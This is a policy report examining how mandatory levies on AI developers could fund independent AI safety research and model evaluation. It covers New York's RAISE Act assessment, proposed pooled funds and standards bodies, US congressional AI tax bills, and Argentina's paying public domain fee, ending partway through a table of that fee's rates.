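# Funding independent AI safety research through mandatory levies on AI developers

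## What a levy is, and who pays for independent AI safety research now

A levy is a compulsory charge that a government places on a defined group of firms or transactions to pay for a stated purpose. Governments have long used levies to make one industry pay for something the wider public wants. French cinemas, for example, hand over part of each ticket's price to support film-making, and British gambling companies pay towards research into gambling harm. Researchers and some legislators now propose a similar charge on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The money would go to safety research and model testing that those companies do not control. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could do serious harm, either because people misuse them or because the systems behave in ways their makers did not intend, and of how to prevent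 it.

The statute behind a levy names in advance what the money is for, whereas a general tax such as corporation tax goes into the government's general budget, and legislators decide each year how to spend it. A fee, such as the price of a passport, buys the payer a specific service, but a cinema pays a ticket levy whether or not it ever shows one of the films the levy supports. A voluntary contribution can go to the same fund as a levy, but the giver can stop giving. These categories overlap in practice, since a regulator's annual licence charge is partly a fee and partly a levy. Lawyers dispute the boundaries because in many countries only the legislature may impose a tax, while an agency may set a fee.

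Most levies are earmarked, which means the law reserves the income for one purpose and keeps it out of the general budget. Earmarking is strong when a statute directs every payment into a separate fund, and weak when a minister only promises to spend an equal amount on the purpose, since a later minister can drop the promise.

Suppose a statute charges the firms in an industry 1% of their sales for a named fund. If their sales total 200 million a year, the fund receives 2 million. Sales are the base of this levy, the quantity to which the rate applies. If customers switch to a product the statute does not cover and sales fall to 120 million, the fund's income drops to 1.2 million at the same rate. Economists call this base erosion. Legislators can avoid some of it by setting the fund's budget at 2 million and dividing that among the firms according to their share of sales, which makes the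 charge a pro rata assessment. A firm with a quarter of the sales then pays 500,000, even if every firm's sales shrink by the same proportion. But if total sales fall to 120 million, the charge rises to about 1.7% of sales, which gives the firms more reason to object.

A levy also needs a collector to gather the money and an allocator to decide who receives it, and one body may do both. If the levy raises 2 million but the government stops giving the fund 2 million of its own, the fund is no better off. This problem is called substitution.

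### Research, evaluation and supervision

Proposals to fund "AI safety" often treat three jobs with different needs as one. Open-ended research investigates questions nobody can answer yet, such as how to tell from a model's internal computations whether it is being deceptive. It can take years and may fail. Evaluation tests a particular model, often shortly before its release, for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Supervision is the work of a regulator, which can demand documents, check whether companies are obeying the law and penalise those that are not.

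A levy that pays a regulator's salaries may not fund any research. New York's assessment on large developers, the only such levy already in law, pays for supervision. Some bodies have several roles. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release, does its own research and gives grants to outside researchers, but it has no regulatory powers.

For all three, "independent" can mean that the developer does not pay for the work, does not choose it, cannot stop anyone from publishing it, or does not decide who gets access to the model.

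For open-ended research, independence probably depends most on who chooses the topic. An academic who is funded by a developer but completely free to choose the question may be more independent than one with a government grant to answer the government's question. Much of the work needs no one's permission, because researchers can download some models and study them directly. They need the developer's cooperation to study the inside of a closed model.

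All four meanings matter in evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry in which developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Regulators and the public rarely see the terms on scope, access or publication. The developer also decides whether the evaluator will see the next model, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften bad news even if nobody asks it to. OpenAI keeps considerable discretion in its safety framework, which provides for outside testing of dangerous capabilities if the company deems that a release warrants it, and "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored that framework at 25% on third-party replication of evaluations.

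*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and the ability to retrain the model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a non-profit with perhaps 15 to 20 staff, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. So did the UK AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and a budget of tens of millions of pounds. A bigger grant probably wouldn't have got either of them more time. A levy would fund evaluators, but it wouldn't give them more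 access unless the statute also required developers to provide it.

Writing a test is also a separate task from running it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties on grants, and by AI companies. The conflict of interest is clearest when a company writes the test for its own model, though the company may also be the only party with the skill and access to write a good one.

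A regulator is in a stronger position than an evaluator because it can compel firms to cooperate. Regulators in many industries are funded by charges on the firms they oversee, and this seems to harm them less than it would harm an evaluator who needs the client's goodwill. Threats to a regulator's independence are more likely to come from lobbying, or from a minister who can dismiss the agency's head.

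Legislators can also have private firms do part of the checking, as Illinois has done with SB 315. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so "independent" here means only that the auditor is not on the developer's own staff.

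### Where the money comes from

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 public system cards for frontier models. A system card is a report that a company normally publishes when it releases a model, describing what the model can do and how the company tested it. The study listed every evaluation that the cards cited and identified the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by other organisations, or a little over two per system card.

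The same outside evaluators appeared across developers, and some had received money from developers whose models they were helping to evaluate. The same small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also repeatedly supported these evaluators. Because some clustering will appear by chance in a field this small, the researchers compared the concentration they saw with what chance allocation would produce, and found that the actual concentration was significantly greater.

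These figures count evaluations, so the 68% is not a share of spending, and a quick benchmark run presumably counts as much as a long laboratory study. The map also covers only what companies and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment without naming the assessor. Fuller disclosure might reveal more outside work than the cards show, or more developer funding for it.

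Governments run the largest specialist evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, receives £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. In June 2025 the government's multi-year Spending Review allotted it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. In October 2026, after security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, ministers promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

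The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent department. The institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding, close to a quarter of one year's budget. Most of the British money therefore seems to go to testing and in-house research, and a fairly small part reaches independent researchers.

The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A letter from members of Congress, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), compares that with $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and $1.85 billion for the whole agency. In June 2026 a House committee approved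 a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to vote the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

By November 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). One director had lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report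 informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could now alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Public funding has not secured the center's freedom to publish.

Philanthropy funds much of the AI safety research done outside government. Brundage and colleagues say assessment organisations rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers, and estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on dedicated safety evaluation, including those at government institutes. METR, one of the best-known non-profits, has between 21 and 50 staff. Some grants are tiny by the AI industry's standards. Founders Pledge, a charity funder, lists a $63,000 grant to the 400-member EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of comparable evaluation results. The US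 center has adopted the data standard of this coalition, which depends at least partly on small charitable grants.

Philanthropy is a fragile source of funding because there are so few givers. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack commentary, estimates that Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) directs roughly a third of all AI safety funding, and that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 eliminated roughly $32 million a year in grants. These are one commentator's estimates, and the exact numbers may be unreliable, but the FTX collapse clearly shows that safety funding can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety. The commentary also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties don't prove that anyone has biased a grant decision, but they do show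 that philanthropic funding isn't necessarily independent of AI developers.

Developers also pool some money voluntarily through the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. Philanthropists contribute to the fund too. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, which put some distance between the companies and the choice of grants. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes building on it to create a larger pooled AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm evaluations or claims about safety, useful "in appropriate contexts". Because contributions are voluntary, a member company that disliked the results could presumably stop paying.

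Some of the developers' support comes in kind. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million of model credits, meaning prepaid use of their own models, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). For the same initiative, Reuters itemised £100 million of public money for a laboratory and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, so the credits could exceed both together. But credits cost the giver less than their face value, and the recipient can spend them only on the giver's products, not on researchers' salaries.

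Some developers hire an evaluator directly. Koivula and Tlaie list several ways this can go wrong without outright fraud. A small evaluator may come to depend on one company's contracts, and its staff may still hold shares in a developer they used to work for or hope for a job there later. Their example is Arthur Andersen, the auditor that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited honestly. The AI case is, if anything, worse, because accountants had a legal duty to investors and AI evaluators mostly have no comparable duty to anyone.

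Brundage and colleagues list industry-wide levies, payment by insurers, and pools run by a regulator as alternatives. They think even a small levy could support a large expansion of auditing. They do not recommend any of these, because there is little evidence on how such models perform, and most of it comes from other industries.

### Four tests

Comparing a charge on cinema tickets with a charge on AI developers requires common measures, and four seem to cover most of the ways a levy can fall short.

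Steady income is the most basic requirement. A research group that hires people for three years needs to know roughly how much money it will have in the third. Steadiness depends on how much a levy's yield varies from year to year, whether its base has eroded, and whether the government has held back money that the law had earmarked. Fast-growing income may not be steady, since a charge on developers' capital spending could bring in a great deal during a building boom and very little after it.

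Control over spending depends on who allocates the money. A statute may earmark the income for "safety" but let a minister pick each project, in which case the earmark protects little more than the total amount. For AI, the test of independence also has to cover publication and access to models, since an evaluator with a secure budget but no permission to publish is of little use to the public.

Capture means that payers, recipients or administrators steer a levy's money or rules for their own benefit. Payers are the most obvious risk, but established recipients can also sit on the committee that awards the grants, and administrators can let overheads grow. Useful checks are who sits on the board and whether newcomers ever get money.

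The last test is whether a levy survives political and legal attack. Payers always have a reason to lobby against it and sue, while the people who benefit are usually few or don't know that they benefit. A levy that does well on every other test may still be abolished because a new government dislikes it, or struck down because a court decides that it was really a tax and the wrong body imposed it. But age alone is weak evidence of success. Some levies may last because they are too small to be worth a lawsuit, or because the payers have gained enough control over the spending that they no longer mind paying.

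## The charges proposed for AI developers, and the one in law

New York's levy on large AI developers is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley. The other charges are still proposals, and they differ a lot in size and purpose. Two European policy researchers want AI developers to pool money for outside testing. The head of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded body to test models before release. Several members of Congress want to tax AI companies, mostly to help people who lose their jobs.

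### New York's assessment

Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later retraining. The developer and its affiliates must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer owes the levy if it develops, deploys or operates such a model even partly in New York.

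A small AI laboratory inside a conglomerate qualifies because its affiliates' sales count. A start-up that has raised billions but sells very little doesn't qualify, however powerful its model, though it still has to report serious safety incidents.

From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may run a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement, which is mostly about who owns the company, and paid its share of the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Under section 1428(4), these companies are "assessed in pro rata shares by the department to defray the operating expenses", including indirect costs. The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, calculates the charge, collects it and spends the money. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on 10 November, according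 to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Act doesn't specify what the shares must be proportional to, set a budget, or cap what the department may charge. These matters are presumably left to regulations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the department's power to make regulations as broad.

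The choice of formula could matter a good deal to the smaller payers. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and five developers share the bill. Developer A is a conglomerate with revenue of $60 billion, of which $10 billion comes from AI. The other four sell only AI. All figures are invented.

| Developer | Total revenue | AI revenue | Equal shares | Shares by total revenue | Shares by AI revenue |
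|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60bn | $10bn | $2m | $6m | $2m |
| B | $25bn | $25bn | $2m | $2.5m | $5m |
| C | $10bn | $10bn | $2m | $1m | $2m |
| D | $4bn | $4bn | $2m | $0.4m | $0.8m |
| E | $1bn | $1bn | $2m | $0.1m | $0.2m |

Equal shares would cost E 0.2% of its revenue and A about 0.003%. If the department charged by total revenue, A would pay more than half the budget, mostly because of sales unrelated to AI. Charging by AI revenue seems fairer, but somebody would have to decide which of A's sales count as AI, which isn't obvious for products such as a search engine that writes some of its answers with a model.

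The office gets its $10 million under any of these formulas, so the other payers bear the risk of a developer leaving. If the department split the cost in proportion to total revenue and A stopped operating in New York, everyone else's bill would go up two and a half times.

The penalties for not paying look weak. After a hearing, the office may charge a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, or $365,000 a year. That daily charge doesn't seem to apply to a company that files on time and then refuses to pay. For unpaid assessments the office may levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean a penalty on top of the debt, so that a company owing $2 million would pay $4 million in all, or it could mean only the debt. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million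 for each later one, but only for violations such as missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, not for unpaid assessments. Companies will probably pay mainly because a large developer must do so to operate in New York at all, and they seem very unlikely to give up the state's customers over what is likely to be a small charge.

The money pays for supervision, not research. Under the Act, the office registers developers, receives reports of safety incidents and regular summaries of how developers assess the risks of using their own models internally, and writes rules. From January 2028 it must also produce an annual report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could perhaps pay for some outside analysis for that report, but the Act does not provide for research grants or for the office to test models itself.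 Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act gives those third parties neither money nor a right of access.

Whether the levy will last depends partly on the federal government. Wiley's briefing notes that the Act is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a federal law. If Congress overrode the Act, the assessment would end too.

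### A pooled fund for outside testing

The AI Assessment Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie proposed in July 2025, would pay for outside testing, which New York's assessment does not. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, meaning the money it puts into long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. They estimate that the top companies' capital spending is between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor. Five contributors would raise about $50 million to $250 million a year, a large sum in a field where Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million.

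They chose capital spending so that the fund would grow with the industry. But a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company usually records the rent as a running cost, so it would owe little, even if it had trained one of the world's most capable models.

The fund, not the developer, would choose and pay the evaluator, which is the part of the proposal that matters most for independence. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society groups. Evaluators would need a record in red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and good internal security, and would use methods from an approved list. An evaluator that worked with a single developer would have to hand over to another evaluator after a set period, much as listed companies in Britain have to change their auditors. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected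 channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

Koivula and Tlaie model their scheme on the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person, and more than 20 business owners responded by forming an association to inspect and insure boilers. This is a good example of an industry paying for its own inspectors without a law requiring it. But an explosion would have wrecked the owners' own premises first, whereas if an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, its developer would suffer only a small part of the harm. Koivula and Tlaie seem to recognise this difficulty, since they argue that the scheme will eventually need liability laws that make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

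For now the fund is a voluntary pool to which companies "might contribute" at this rate. Its most obvious weakness is that a developer can save up to $50 million a year by staying out, and the developers who care least about outside testing have the most reason to do so. A law making contributions compulsory would fix this and also prevent developers from leaving later.

A statute would have to define capital spending "related to" general-purpose AI precisely enough to stand up in court, whereas a voluntary pool can use looser definitions because nobody is forced to pay. Company accounts don't normally separate this spending from other capital spending, so a tax authority or another collector would need the power to check the companies' figures. The statute would also need a threshold, and New York's pair of conditions, computing power and revenue, is an obvious model.

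A mandatory levy would also change whom the administrator answers to. A non-profit that spends voluntary contributions answers mainly to its contributors and its board. Once the law compels the payments, the non-profit is spending something very close to public money, and a legislature would want to audit it and probably to have some say in who sits on the board. The rules on who can be an evaluator would then deserve more suspicion than they get in the proposal. In a field this small, requiring a "demonstrated track record" favours the few organisations that already have one. If those organisations help to write the criteria, they can keep newcomers out.

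A compulsory charge would ease one antitrust concern. Competitors who pool money and agree on how to spend it may face antitrust problems, and using an independent administrator is partly a way to avoid them. If a statute sets the payments, the companies have not made an agreement with each other.

The larger developers already pay into the AI Safety Fund and hire some evaluators directly, and they could stop doing both on the grounds that they now pay a levy. A levy also wouldn't give evaluators access to the models. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted analysis as ways to provide enough access without exposing a developer's secrets, but these help only if the developer is willing in principle to allow it.

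### A standards body on the FINRA model

In the United States, the proposal that has attracted the most official interest would combine testing with some of the powers of a regulator. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A broker that deals with the public generally has to be a member. FINRA gets no money from Congress. Its members pay an annual assessment based on their revenue, charges for each branch and each registered employee, a small fee on trades, and fees for services such as reviewing new share offerings. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes. It sets its own charges but has to file any changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises it, which can block them. For brokers, these charges work much like a levy, except that a private body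 collects them.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a similar Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July 2026. Developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Taking part would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The plan leaves open how the body would be financed, so there is no base or rate to assess yet, though bodies of this type are normally funded by their industry. The body would presumably collect the money and decide how to spend it, as FINRA does.

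Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal along the same lines, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. It was still a proposal in mid-September. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes the Treasury's version as a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. That same week the President posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which suggested little support for any new regulator.

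Reporting to a Treasury official would be a significant departure from the FINRA model. The SEC oversees FINRA, and its several commissioners were originally meant to be safe from dismissal over a disagreement with the president. But according to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. An AI standards body under the Treasury would therefore be funded by the industry and indirectly supervised by the President, so a developer with friends in the White House could put pressure on it through both its funding and its supervision.

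Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom are former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and at NIST, think a FINRA-like body could work, but they object to industry money in one part of it. They would split the work into three parts and fund each separately. Industry could pay for the shared testing tools, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI systems. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations. Only neutral money could fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", because "no dollar generated by an AI company should influence the process" of writing the standards for AI companies.

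Their main evidence is the credit-rating industry before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison fits the present market for AI evaluation well, since a developer can take its next contract to a more lenient evaluator, just as a bond issuer could go to a more lenient agency. It fits a FINRA-style body less well, because a single body that every developer has to use doesn't compete for clients and so has less reason to be lenient.

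Influence over such a body can also grow slowly, however, through what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift". FINRA requires public representatives on its board to outnumber industry representatives, but the public members' interests can change over the years until the board no longer puts the public first. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that allies such as the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would accept an American body with industry funding as the judge of international standards.

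The first argument for letting industry pay is that there is no one else to do it, given how little Congress spends on the government's own testing center. Nguyen and colleagues want neutral funding but don't name a source. If it came from Congress, the people writing the standards would depend on a vote every year. Nguyen and colleagues do accept that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing. Besides salaries, the body would have to spend heavily on security, because holding unreleased models from every leading developer would make it a prime target for foreign spies.

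Accounting offers a more encouraging precedent than credit ratings. According to Gadinis, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was essentially a club. It changed because the SEC refused to recognise its rules otherwise. From 2001 the members of the new board worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who could sit on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to follow the board's standards.

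The United States kept its own standard-setter, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which has a similar structure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to pay a fee towards its budget, based on their market value. Like New York's assessment, the fee is pro rata, and it funds rules that bind the companies paying it. But accounting standards, unlike AI safety standards, have a strong constituency in investors, who lose money when the rules are lax and can afford to lobby for stricter ones.

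Taken literally, the rule against any dollar from an AI company would exclude a compulsory levy and part of the general budget, since AI companies and their staff pay taxes. But Nguyen and colleagues seem to fear a payer who can give less when the standards are strict. A levy at a fixed rate mostly removes that power, although the payers can still lobby the legislature to lower the rate. One of their own recommendations would partly remove it too. They want each developer to sign a single agreement covering several years of funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one.

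Without such an agreement, even good access can lapse. Gadinis reports that METR had a month with unreleased models at four laboratories in the spring of 2026, but it has no guarantee of another next year.

### The tax bills in Congress

The charges under discussion in Congress are much larger and are not meant to fund safety research. Five proposals appeared between June and September 2026. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, an August round-up for a tax news service, covers four of them, and Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) covers the fifth.

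| Sponsor and proposal | What it would tax | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders, American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half the shares of large AI companies | Direct payments to the public, health care, education, housing, environment |
| Rep. Greg Casar, AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Tokens or AI revenue | Grants to create jobs |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas, Data Center Community Reinvestment Act | Electricity used by data centres, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Public lands, affordable housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
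| Sen. Ron Wyden, draft proposal | Gross receipts of data-centre operators | Still open, with priority for people whom AI harms economically |
| Sen. Mark Kelly, AI Horizon Fund | Digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits" | Worker programmes, small businesses, unemployment benefits |

None of the uses in the right-hand column is AI safety research or model evaluation. But a few clauses come close, and their details are useful to anyone who wants to add a share for safety.

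Casar's bill has the most developed design. A token is a small chunk of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Under the bill, a company would pay a tax on the value of the tokens it sells or a tax on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The rates start at about 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary of the bill. At those rates, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and $12 billion worth of tokens would pay $300 million on its revenue, because the tax on its tokens would be only $240 million. Charging the higher of the two presumably makes it harder to avoid the tax by giving tokens away inside another product or selling the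 product cheaply to a related company.

All the receipts would go into a trust fund, a strong form of earmarking. A new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department would use the fund to make grants to states, cities, tribes, unions, non-profits and educational institutions to pay people for work the public needs. The tax rate would rise if unemployment did, so that the program could grow when more people needed jobs. Linking the rate to unemployment makes sense for a jobs program but would make much less sense for safety research, because the need for that research depends on what the models can do, and they could become much more dangerous without any rise in unemployment.

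Leddy notes that scientific research is one area where the grants could create jobs. A university could perhaps use a grant to hire someone to study AI safety, but it would compete with nurseries, care homes and house-builders for the money and be judged mainly on the jobs it created. PolicyRisk also lists $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work, which is the only AI research the bill clearly funds.

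Sanders's bill would collect shares instead of cash. It applies to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI services, data centres, AI computing hardware or advanced robotics, according to the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, and it would owe more whenever it issued shares after that. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Congress could draw 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, or up to $350 billion on that estimate.

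The bill tries to address safety through ownership rather than spending. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and put representatives on company boards, with public safety among its stated goals. Nobody who had worked for one of these companies in the previous two years could join the commission, and commissioners, their spouses and their dependents couldn't own shares in one. A safety levy could copy these sensible rules against capture. The President could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection is probably much weaker after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

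But if the public received payments that depended on the value of AI companies, voters and legislators would have a reason to dislike any safety rule that lowered that value. A levy of a small percentage of revenue creates a much weaker incentive of the same kind.

Kelly's bill has the loosest wording. According to Roll Call, the fund's purposes include "mitigating harms associated with increased adoption of artificial intelligence", which a determined administrator might stretch to cover safety research. But the programs Roll Call describes are about work: paid routes into jobs that depend on human contact, help for small businesses, and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. Congress would provide $30 billion at the start, which the fund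 would repay over time, so that it could begin work before the taxes had raised much. A safety levy could be started the same way with far less money.

An excess-profits tax would probably raise nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at present, though it would probably raise quite a lot from the chip and cloud companies that sell to them. The three developers aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). Ramzanali, who has publicly supported Casar's bill, also lists taxes on revenue, tokens, chips and data centres as options, and these would raise money whether or not a developer made a profit.

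Economists have objected to several of these bills. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing about which tax to choose before deciding what it is for. Leddy reports that they think a special tax on AI would do much less than its supporters hope, and might slow the use of AI without making much difference to the national debt. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes, worry that ending tax breaks for data centres would drive investment abroad.

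These objections seem much weaker against a levy for safety research. Its purpose would be specific, and it wouldn't have to raise enough to affect the national debt or slow anything down. At 0.05% of capital spending, a company would pay $50,000 for every $100 million it spent on a data centre, which would give it little reason to build in another country.

Even a small share of one of the larger taxes would greatly increase funding for AI safety research. If Casar's tax applied to $100 billion of AI revenue, it would raise $3 billion, and 1% of that would be $30 million, three times the most that the US testing center could receive in 2026. Securing that share would be politically difficult because these bills promise voters jobs, housing and benefits, and safety researchers would be asking for part of that money.

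Neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September, according to Roll Call. Only Wyden asked the public how to spend the proceeds. Suggestions were due by 31 August, and he planned to release a fuller draft of his proposal in the autumn.

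## Argentina's fee on works in the public domain

Nobody knows yet how a levy on AI developers would hold up over decades, but some levies on other industries have lasted that long. Since 1958, Argentina has required people who perform, broadcast or print the works of long-dead authors to pay a state arts fund.

Copyright in Argentina generally lasts for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, after which the work enters the public domain. Nobody needs permission to use it then, but unlike in most countries, users still have to pay a fee. A theatre that stages *Fuenteovejuna*, a Spanish play first published in 1619, owes the same percentage of its ticket sales as it would for a play by a living writer. The money goes to the Fondo Nacional de las Artes (National Fund for the Arts), a state body that gives artists grants, prizes and loans.

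Lawyers call this arrangement *domaine public payant*, or "paying public domain". Uruguay, Paraguay, Senegal and a few other countries also have one, while Italy, France, Brazil and Mexico have abolished theirs. The idea goes back at least to Victor Hugo, who argued in the nineteenth century that income from dead authors' works should support young authors.

Supporters in Argentina also argue that free old plays compete unfairly with new ones, because theatres have a reason to prefer them and living playwrights lose work. Maximiliano Marzetti, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the fee at Erasmus University Rotterdam, thinks this misunderstands unfair competition. The law against it deals with dishonest conduct, such as lying about a rival's goods, and there is nothing dishonest about a play being cheap. *Stellingen behorende bij het proefschrift van Maximiliano Marzetti*, the propositions that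 accompanied the thesis, sarcastically suggests burning all the books in the public domain if the aim is to protect sales of copyrighted ones.

### The decree and the rates

The same propositions date the fee to 1954, but other sources correctly date it to 1958. Its legal basis is Decree-Law 1224 of 3 February 1958, which the Argentine justice ministry reprints in *Derecho de autor. Compendio normativo* (2024). Article 6(c) introduced the fee and assigned the proceeds to the new arts fund. The decree appeared in the official gazette on 14 February 1958, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A military government held power at the time, and its provisional president issued the decree in place of Congress, without parliamentary debate.

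The decree also gave the fund 10% of the admission price at dances that used recorded music instead of live musicians, and 5% of the price of radio and television advertisements. The state contributed 200 million pesos in government bonds as starting capital. An implementing decree issued a few months later allowed the fund to spend the interest on the bonds but normally not the bonds themselves. By 2018 the public-domain fee was the fund's main source of income, according to an internal audit by the Fondo Nacional de las Artes (2018).

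The implementing decree left the rates to the fund, provided that they didn't exceed the rates for copyrighted works. The fund can therefore raise its own income without asking Congress, up to that ceiling. Its rulebook, the Fondo Nacional de las Artes' *Cuerpo Legal sobre derechos de Dominio Público Pagante* (1978), has changed several times since and gained a set of digital rates in 2022. These are the rates for some of the main uses:

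| Use of a public-domain work | Fee | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Play performed live | Same as for a copyrighted play | Argentores (playwrights' society) |
| Concert | Same as for copyrighted music | SADAIC (composers' society) |
| Music on radio or television | 10% of what the station owes for copyrighted music | SADAIC |
| Music at a dance venue | 5% of what the venue owes for copyrighted music | SADAIC |
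| Printed book | 1% of the retail price | The fund |
| Translation or adaptation of an old work | 0.8% of the retail price, or 0.5% for children's books | The fund |
| Book posted online | A fixed yearly amount per work | The fund |
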